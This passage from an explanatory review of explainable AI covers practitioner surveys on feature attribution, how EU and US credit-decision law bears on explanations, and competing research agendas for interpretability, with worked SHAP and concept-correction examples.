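The scores describe what a system offers, not what anyone learned from it, and each system gets the level of its most advanced feature. The scores depend heavily on judgement. The first two raters initially agreed on only about half of them, and the team revised the definitions of the levels as it went along. The team scored the paper on sanity checks for saliency maps as a level 2 system, although that paper used the maps as material for an experiment rather than as explanations for users.

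### What practitioners report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people who had used explanations in a recent project. Nine had used only interpretable models, so the main results cover the other 34. About 71% of these worked in academia, so the results reflect practice among researchers more than in banks or hospitals.

Feature attribution still dominates in this group. Of the 34 respondents, 24 (70.6%) had used it, and they named 16 techniques. By contrast, only 18% of the conference papers were mainly about attribution, while 31% were mainly about concepts and 19% about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Respondents mostly chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%). Only 29.4% said rigorous research supported their choice.

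Fifteen respondents (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The most common check was to compare explanations with expert knowledge (15 respondents), which favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Twelve respondents used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Five did not check and assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

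Nevertheless, 26 of the 34 (76.5%) said that explanations had helped them at least moderately. At least seven of these 26 must have been among the 15 who did not know how to check explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn of selection bias, because people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Even a random sample of 34 would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. People can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Suh and colleagues cite a study in which experts were vastly overconfident about explanations they had helped to design.

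The nine people who used only interpretable models were more satisfied. Seven said the models had helped significantly, and two said they had helped moderately. But three of the nine also did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

Deployment alone, as with PREDICT in New Zealand or Anthropic's monitors, doesn't show that explanations improve decisions. In one deployment that reached the courts, the explanation of a credit score seems to have been wrong. The dispute led to the most detailed ruling so far on what European law requires.

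### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to her rejection. An Austrian court had already ruled this explanation insufficient, and another court asked what the firm had to provide.

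The judges held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people contest a decision. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as concise and intelligible. The firm must explain its system even if it is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), people must be able to understand which data the firm used and how.

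The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful, although the judgment sets no test for this. Attribution scores can help show which data mattered, but they are worse at showing how. Suppose a lender approves an application when $x_1 \cdot x_2$ is at least 3, and an applicant has $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. With a zero baseline, SHAP splits the product equally, giving each feature a score of 1. These scores don't show that the applicant would be approved if $x_2$ rose by 0.5 or $x_1$ rose by 1. On their own, they would probably fall short of what the judges described.

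The lender can find these changes by running the model on altered data, and the answers are faithful for every change it tries. They can still be incomplete, because an applicant who hears only about $x_1$ doesn't learn that a smaller change to $x_2$ would also have worked. The relevant change may also involve something the applicant can't alter, such as age. Knowing that won't help them get the loan, but it could help them challenge the decision as discriminatory.

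Checking a firm's explanation may require information that the firm wants to keep secret. An expert in the Austrian case proposed that the firm disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it scored the woman. These would help show whether the firm had really used the rule it stated, but they could reveal other people's data. Under the judgment, a firm that objects on these grounds, or because of trade secrets, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country's law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

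### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on an AI system's output ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It also applies when a person makes the final decision. The article covers most of the kinds of system the Act lists as high-risk, including those for assessing credit.

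An attribution score can provide at most part of this. Suppose a model gives an applicant 62 points, the bank's policy requires 65, and a loan officer is also concerned about a missing payslip. SHAP can divide the 62 points among the model's inputs, but it doesn't cover the threshold, the payslip or how much weight the officer gave the score, all of which may be main elements of the decision.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of its rules shortly before that date. Under the Act's amended *Article 113*, the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set most of the duties for them apply to the listed uses only from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that the postponement covers credit assessment.

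The right to an explanation in Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply yet. The amended dates don't settle whether a rejected applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. In the meantime, the GDPR still covers fully automated decisions.

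### Adverse-action notices in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders who reject an applicant to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and that more than four are unlikely to be helpful. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

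Attribution scores fit this rule much better than they fit the European rules. For credit scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. If the system adds up points, the first method ranks the factors in the same order as SHAP with all applicants as the baseline.

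The two methods can give different reasons for the same rejection. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for credit history. All applicants average 30 and 22, so the shortfalls are 10 and 7, and income is the main reason. Applicants who only just passed average 25 and 27, so the shortfalls are 5 and 12, and credit history is the main reason. The lender may use either baseline and need not say in the notice which one it used.

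The commentary also accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar. Similarity is hard to judge for a model with interactions, because the points a factor contributes depend on the other factors. Retraining can also change the reasons, as in the lending simulation described earlier, but the notice concerns the model that made the decision.

Ranking reasons by their SHAP scores can also leave an important one off the list. Suppose a model contains two nearly identical measures of income, and each has a SHAP score of −4. If four unrelated factors score −5 each, they fill the usual four places, although income lowered the total by 8. The commentary does not allow a lender to leave out a principal reason. A lender can avoid this mistake by adding up the scores of related features before ranking them.

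## Proposed agendas for the next phase of explainable AI

Researchers disagree about whether post-hoc explanation methods are worth repairing further, for example by adding up the SHAP scores of related features. Since 2023, several groups have published agendas for the field that differ on what explanations are for and how to produce them.

### Using explanations to repair models

Samek (2025), in *Next-Generation Explainable AI*, credits early explanation methods with exposing "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious movements. For example, a classifier might recognise horse pictures by a copyright watermark that many of them carry. Samek wants explanations to show what such a cue is and how the model uses it, as well as where it is, and to help people debug and improve the model.

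In his 2024 lecture, Samek demonstrates the repair on photographs of skin lesions. Software first groups the heat maps of many pictures by similarity, and a person looks at typical examples from each group. Among aeroplane pictures, this revealed a group in which the classifier relied on an artefact at the edge of the image. Grouping heat maps works poorly when a cue moves or rotates between pictures, so Samek also groups pictures by concept. One suspicious concept in the skin photographs was skin-marker ink, for which the researchers learned a concept vector $h$, as in TCAV.

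The simplest correction needs no retraining. It replaces the activity $a$ with

$$a' = a - (a \cdot h - c)\,h,$$

where $h$ has length 1 and $c$ is the average of $a \cdot h$ in pictures without ink. Suppose the activity is $(3, 4)$, the ink direction is $(0, 1)$ and the score for "malignant" is $a_1 + 0.5a_2 = 5$. If $c$ is 1, the corrected activity is $(3, 1)$ and the score falls to 3.5. Another version retrains the network with a penalty that grows when a small change along $h$ alters the output. After correcting for ink, the researchers looked again and found that the network also relied on sticking plasters, and later on rulers.

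The main risk is that the vector $h$ represents more than ink. If doctors mostly mark worrying lesions, $h$ may also contain signs of malignancy, in which case the correction removes medical information. Someone also has to recognise the artefact, which participants in the experiment on unknown spurious cues rarely did without a warning. But researchers can test the correction without trusting any explanation, by adding ink to clean pictures and checking whether the prediction changes less than it did before the correction.

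In Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, Samek predicts that the field will move away from purely post-hoc analysis and make explanation part of how people and AI interact. His repair procedure still uses attribution to find the artefacts.

### A portfolio of methods

Samek also co-wrote *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a 19-author manifesto that lists 27 open problems in nine categories. According to the manifesto, researchers in different disciplines work on these problems separately and don't agree on priorities. The problems include the limits of attribution. For example, if a heat map highlights the teeth of a 20-year-old whom a model labels "young adult", the user can't tell whether the model responded to white teeth or to a smile.

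One proposal is to combine attribution with other approaches, so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Their results could be combined into a majority view or, better, a list of hypotheses, each rated for plausibility by how many methods support it. Another proposal, for generative models, is to train networks so that their internal structure is more modular and so easier to analyse.

A vote can go wrong when the methods address different questions. In the product model at $(2, 1)$, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and removing one feature all rate the two features equally, so a majority vote would too. Only the gradient ranks $x_2$ first, but its ranking is the right one for someone who can add one unit to one feature, as shown earlier. A list of hypotheses would at least preserve the disagreement, but counting votes is still a poor measure of plausibility when several methods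 share the same limitation.

Longo and colleagues also want more experiments with people. They cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 studies of counterfactual explanations (which state what change to the input would alter the result) included human evaluation. To make up for small or unrepresentative samples, they propose adding virtual participants run by AI. This could help with planning an experiment, but researchers would need results from people to check that the virtual participants behave as people do. The manifesto is also too broad to give much guidance on which of its 27 problems to solve first.

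### Neural networks that are interpretable by design

*The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2025) starts from what people need when they use a prediction to make a decision. An explanation should arrive within seconds and match the model's computation, or at least come with a level of confidence. It should also suggest an action, make sense to people outside computer science, and stay consistent across similar cases.

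Swamy and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods often fail these requirements. Computing an explanation can take tens of minutes, and most methods don't report how certain the explanation is. People asked to judge explanations tend to prefer those that match what they already believed. Like Rudin, Swamy and colleagues want models that provide their own explanations, but they expect large neural networks to remain dominant, so they look for ways to make those networks interpretable.

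Their first route is adaptive routing, in a design called InterpretCC. People sort the input features into meaningful groups, and each group gets its own small "expert" network. For each input, another part of the model decides which experts to activate. Suppose a university wants to predict whether a student will fail, using attendance, quiz results and forum posts as the groups. If the model activates only the quiz expert for one student, the explanation is that the prediction used quiz results. The model can activate more experts for harder cases, so it doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy on them to keep easy cases simple.

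Swamy and colleagues aim to guarantee that this explanation matches the model's behaviour, but the design they describe doesn't do so. The part that chooses the experts can use every feature, so attendance could determine which expert the model activates and still not appear in the explanation, like troponin in Jethani and colleagues' example. Each expert may also be a black box for the features in its group.

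The second route, temporal diagnostics, examines copies of a model saved at different points in training. For a language model, researchers extract a graph of the facts each copy has learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and compare the graphs. If the model has learned capitals but not dates, they can add training examples about dates. This can help developers, but it doesn't seem to count as interpretable design, because the network is an ordinary one, the diagnosis comes from outside it, and a person affected by a prediction learns nothing about that prediction.

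Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that neither route meets all five needs. InterpretCC is useful for choosing an action only if people can act on the features, which they could not in a breast cancer task that used groups of cell nucleus measurements. Temporal diagnostics are too slow for real-time use. Their accuracy also depends on how many skills the tests cover, because a narrow set of tests may miss weaknesses, but a broad set may be hard to understand.

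### Definitions and tests before new methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, think that researchers have mistakenly been building methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. They support this diagnosis with their surveys of papers and practitioners, described earlier, and group the missing foundations into four challenges.

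**Definitions.** Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as an explanation or a "concept". Many methods also have settings with no stated meaning, such as the neighbourhood in LIME or the number of active features in a sparse autoencoder. Counterfactual explanations are better defined because they have a precise objective, which is to find the smallest feasible change to the input that would alter the prediction. A definition has to specify what the researcher is explaining and to whom, but it need not be mathematical.

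**Properties.** An explanation usually has to be faithful, but faithfulness isn't enough. A heat map may correctly mark the lesion on a mammogram, but it doesn't help a radiologist who has already found the lesion decide whether to do a biopsy. Moshkovitz and colleagues call the missing property completeness, meaning that an explanation covers enough of the model's behaviour for its intended use ("coverage" in the terms used here). They also note that an explanation doesn't need to be faithful when a user only wants to know whether to rely on an output.

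Researchers can evaluate an explanation method by proving that it has a property, measuring the property automatically, or testing whether its explanations improve people's performance. They rarely connect the three. Longo and colleagues welcome Quantus, a software package with more than 30 automatic measures, as a step towards standard evaluation. Moshkovitz and colleagues would first ask whether any of those measures predicts success at a task, and warn of metrics that are mathematically precise but meaningless in practice.

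They propose treating each automatic measure as a hypothesis about a particular human task. Suppose auditors look for a planted fault in a credit model, using explanations from four methods. The methods score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on an erasure test, and the auditors find the fault in 30%, 38%, 47% and 55% of trials. The erasure test then looks like a reasonable way to evaluate a fifth method without another experiment with auditors. If the auditors' rates were instead 47%, 30%, 55% and 38%, the erasure score would be almost useless for choosing a method.

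Four methods are too few to establish such a relationship, and the relationship may not hold once developers optimise for the erasure score. A measure that predicts how well auditors find faults also may not predict how well loan officers decide. The proposal would therefore reduce the number of human experiments, but each new task would still need some.

**Action.** An explanation often reveals a problem without giving anyone a way to fix it. A developer can change the training data, while a doctor may want to impose a safety rule but have no authority to retrain the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues want systems to specify who may change what, and how a correction affects the model. Even a simple mechanism can help, such as generating several different counterfactuals and letting users choose those that fit their goals. Moshkovitz and colleagues limit this challenge to explanations meant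 to support action, since they accept that understanding a model can be a goal in itself.

### The five-point checklist and its critics

Moshkovitz and colleagues turn these challenges into a checklist for papers.

| Criterion | Good practice | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | A precise objective, tied to a use and a user | Circular or undefined goals |
| Falsifiable claims | An experiment could refute the main claim | Claims treated as axioms |
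| Faithfulness | A test that fits the stated objective | A picture offered as validation |
| Application | A concrete real-world use | Vague claims such as "helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | Tests with users in the intended setting | Only synthetic metrics |

If researchers can't run a test in the real setting, they can use an automatic measure validated for the task instead. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, adds that the list is a direction for the field rather than a set of requirements, and that the group's own papers don't necessarily meet it. He makes an exception for falsifiability, and advises authors to consider removing claims that no experiment could easily refute.

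One objection to the agenda is that current methods may be too flawed to build on, so researchers should discard them and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations are mainly goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that quick methods are useful to practitioners now. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that sound principles will lead to larger gains in the long run, but offer no evidence about how long that would take.

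Critics can also point to deep learning, where methods worked years before anyone could explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning was clear because everyone could see whether predictions improved. This is their best argument, but it doesn't show that building methods is a waste of time. Researchers developed the sanity checks and ROAR in response to existing attribution methods, and without methods to test, it would have been hard to work out what the tests should detect.

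It is also unclear how to measure progress. Srinivas hopes for a well-defined challenge that would do for explainability what the ImageNet contest did for image recognition. However, the paper rejects a single universal benchmark because users and tasks differ. Benchmarks for particular tasks would fit this argument better, though progress on one might not carry over to another.

The agenda reasonably exempts research that studies model internals only to understand deep learning. But many papers on sparse autoencoders claim practical use as well as scientific interest, and the checklist should apply to their claims of practical use. The paper also says that many modern models, including language models, have no known design that makes them interpretable. Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues describe as inherently interpretable, is only a partial counterexample, because its concept layer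 explains only the last step of the computation.

### Comparing models instead of methods

In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that computer vision researchers have spent too much effort comparing interpretability tools, which they consider mature, and too little finding out whether newer models are easier or harder to understand. Researchers can use existing tools to compare what different models represent, but measuring whether the people who rely on a model can understand it is harder. Colin and colleagues want independent evaluators to do this, because experts may merely confirm what they expect.

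*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that explaining a model and evaluating it belong together, whereas current evaluations mostly record outcomes such as benchmark accuracy. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want to compare models that predict equally well but rely on different evidence. However, they would dispute that the tools are ready. If a comparison uses an unreliable method, a difference between two models may come from the method.

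Colin and Serre had met this problem in an earlier study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). It examined a standard test in which people see pictures that strongly activate a part of a network and pictures that don't, then choose which of two new pictures also activates it. By this test, a convolutional network, ResNet-50, had seemed easier to understand than a transformer, ViT-B/32, because people answered correctly 83% of the time for the first and 80% for the second. The researchers then replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones that carried almost no information. Guessing would have given 50%, but people scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer, probably by ruling out the wrong answer. Relative to these baselines, people scored higher on the transformer.

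### The checklist applied to a published method

Their replacement test makes a good case for the checklist. It uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from each model and selects those that matter most for classifying a fixed set of 559 photographs. A participant sees nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, with heat maps, and an artificial image that also activates it. The participant then clicks on a new photograph where the feature should respond. A score of 50 is chance level and 100 is perfect. In a second task, participants describe the feature in words. The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

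The largest model trained on labelled pictures scored 86 on the clicking task. Four foundation models, which learn from much broader data for use in many tasks, scored between 71 and 80. The descriptions also fitted the foundation models' features less well. Participants felt most confident describing the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task, so their confidence was a poor guide to their understanding.

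The test is clearly defined because it measures whether a person can predict where a feature responds in a new photograph. But the checklist also requires a link to a use and a user, and the study doesn't specify who needs this ability or for what decision.

Its main claim is falsifiable, since the foundation models could have scored higher. A second claim, that interpretability is unrelated to a model's capability, has weaker support. With only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to reach statistical significance. The correlation between segmentation performance (how well a model divides a picture into objects) and how well the descriptions fitted was −0.77. This suggests a trade-off, but six models are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

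The faithfulness result is mixed. The researchers score each click against a heat map from RISE, which randomly masks parts of the picture to estimate which parts a feature responds to. They use this map as a proxy for the right answer, although masked pictures may be unlike those the model was trained on. A second attribution method produced broadly the same ranking of models, which is reassuring, but it could share some of RISE's errors. The autoencoder may also miss features that the model uses or combine several into one, so a low score may be partly due to the autoencoder.

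The study mentions medicine and self-driving cars but has no concrete **application**. It also lacks an **evaluation in context**, because the participants were paid online volunteers, not doctors or safety inspectors. The scores compare how predictable features are to ordinary observers, which is useful for research, but they don't show that a hospital should prefer a model scoring 86 over one scoring 71. To test that, researchers could measure whether doctors notice more of the first model's mistakes. If higher scores reliably went with better detection, the clicking task would qualify as a validated measure under the checklist.

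### Replacing explanations with expert verification

Afroogh and colleagues reject the aim of explaining black boxes to users, which Moshkovitz and colleagues want to pursue more carefully. They argue that faithful explanations of a complex model are too complicated for users, while simple ones misrepresent it. They also object that people mistake explanations of a model for explanations of the world. If LIME highlights age in a loan decision, a user may conclude that age affects creditworthiness, although LIME describes only the model. They cite, among other evidence, a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased AI with explanations. The study shows that the explanations didn't protect the clinicians from the bias, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the drop in accuracy.

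In place of explanations for users, the February 2026 paper proposes a programme with four parts:

- In "interactive AI", experts in a field test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify systems that perform well.
- "AI epistemology" develops scientific foundations for deciding what a model's output can justify.
- "User-sensible AI" adapts systems to particular communities, with experts as intermediaries.
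- "Model-centred interpretability" studies how models work, without presenting the results as facts about the world.

Afroogh and colleagues compare a certified AI system to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades because clinical tests showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how. The comparison is persuasive about whether a system works, but paracetamol stays the same substance, while a company can update a model after certification and the people it assesses can change. Tests can also miss a shortcut that appears in the test data too, such as the snow in photographs of wolves. And a rejected applicant can't learn from a certificate based on average performance what counted against her or whether her own case was a mistake. Afroogh and colleagues say that a system that was always right would need no explanation, but even a correctly rejected applicant may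 want to know what to change.

Their most general argument is that any explanation of a black box must either be unfaithful or have unknown faithfulness. They define a post-hoc explanation as a second, approximate model or a set of importance scores. They reason that if the second model were completely faithful, the original model would be interpretable and would need no explanation.

An explanation can be completely faithful on a specific question without describing the whole model. For example, a logic-based explanation might prove that an applicant's value of $x_1 = 2$ guarantees approval. The proof is completely faithful on whether $x_1$ is enough, but the network is still a black box because the proof doesn't show what happens at $x_1 = 1.3$ or how the weights produce the decision. Similarly, a lender can run the model once to find out whether an extra €5,000 of income would have led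 to approval, and the answer is faithful even though the network is still a black box.

Faithfulness alone doesn't make a model understandable either, as the authors' complaint about complicated explanations implies. Their argument does work against the claim that a simple surrogate matches a complex model everywhere, which is close to Rudin's argument. It also raises a fair practical question about attribution scores, because we often don't know whether they faithfully answer the user's question.

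### Reform or abandon post-hoc explanation?

The agendas differ more on who should use the tools than on the tools themselves. The training methods described earlier, which keep an ordinary architecture but make its explanations easier to check, fall between the positions in the table.

| Agenda | Post-hoc explanation | What it would do next |
|---|---|---|
| Samek | Keep | Use concept-level explanations to repair models |
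| Colin and colleagues | Keep | Use existing tools to compare models, and test people's understanding |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Keep where no interpretable model is feasible | Define the task and test explanations on it |
| Longo and colleagues | Combine with intrinsic explanation | Use several methods together |
| Swamy and colleagues | Drop | Build interpretable neural networks |
| Afroogh and colleagues | Drop as a way to win users' trust | Certify systems, and analyse models for developers |

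Even Afroogh and colleagues accept that attribution can help developers find faults, so they don't object to much of Samek's programme. Swamy and colleagues go further and want the model itself to provide the explanation that a patient or student sees. Their argument depends on designs whose explanations actually account for the prediction, and InterpretCC doesn't yet meet that standard.

An experiment with users could compare certification with explanation. One group of doctors would see a certified model's recommendation and its error rate for similar patients, while a second group would also see an explanation. If the explanation didn't help doctors reject more of the model's wrong recommendations, or led them to reject more of its right ones, the result would support Afroogh and colleagues for that task. If it helped doctors reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more right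 ones, a hospital would have a reason to keep the explanation as well as the certification.
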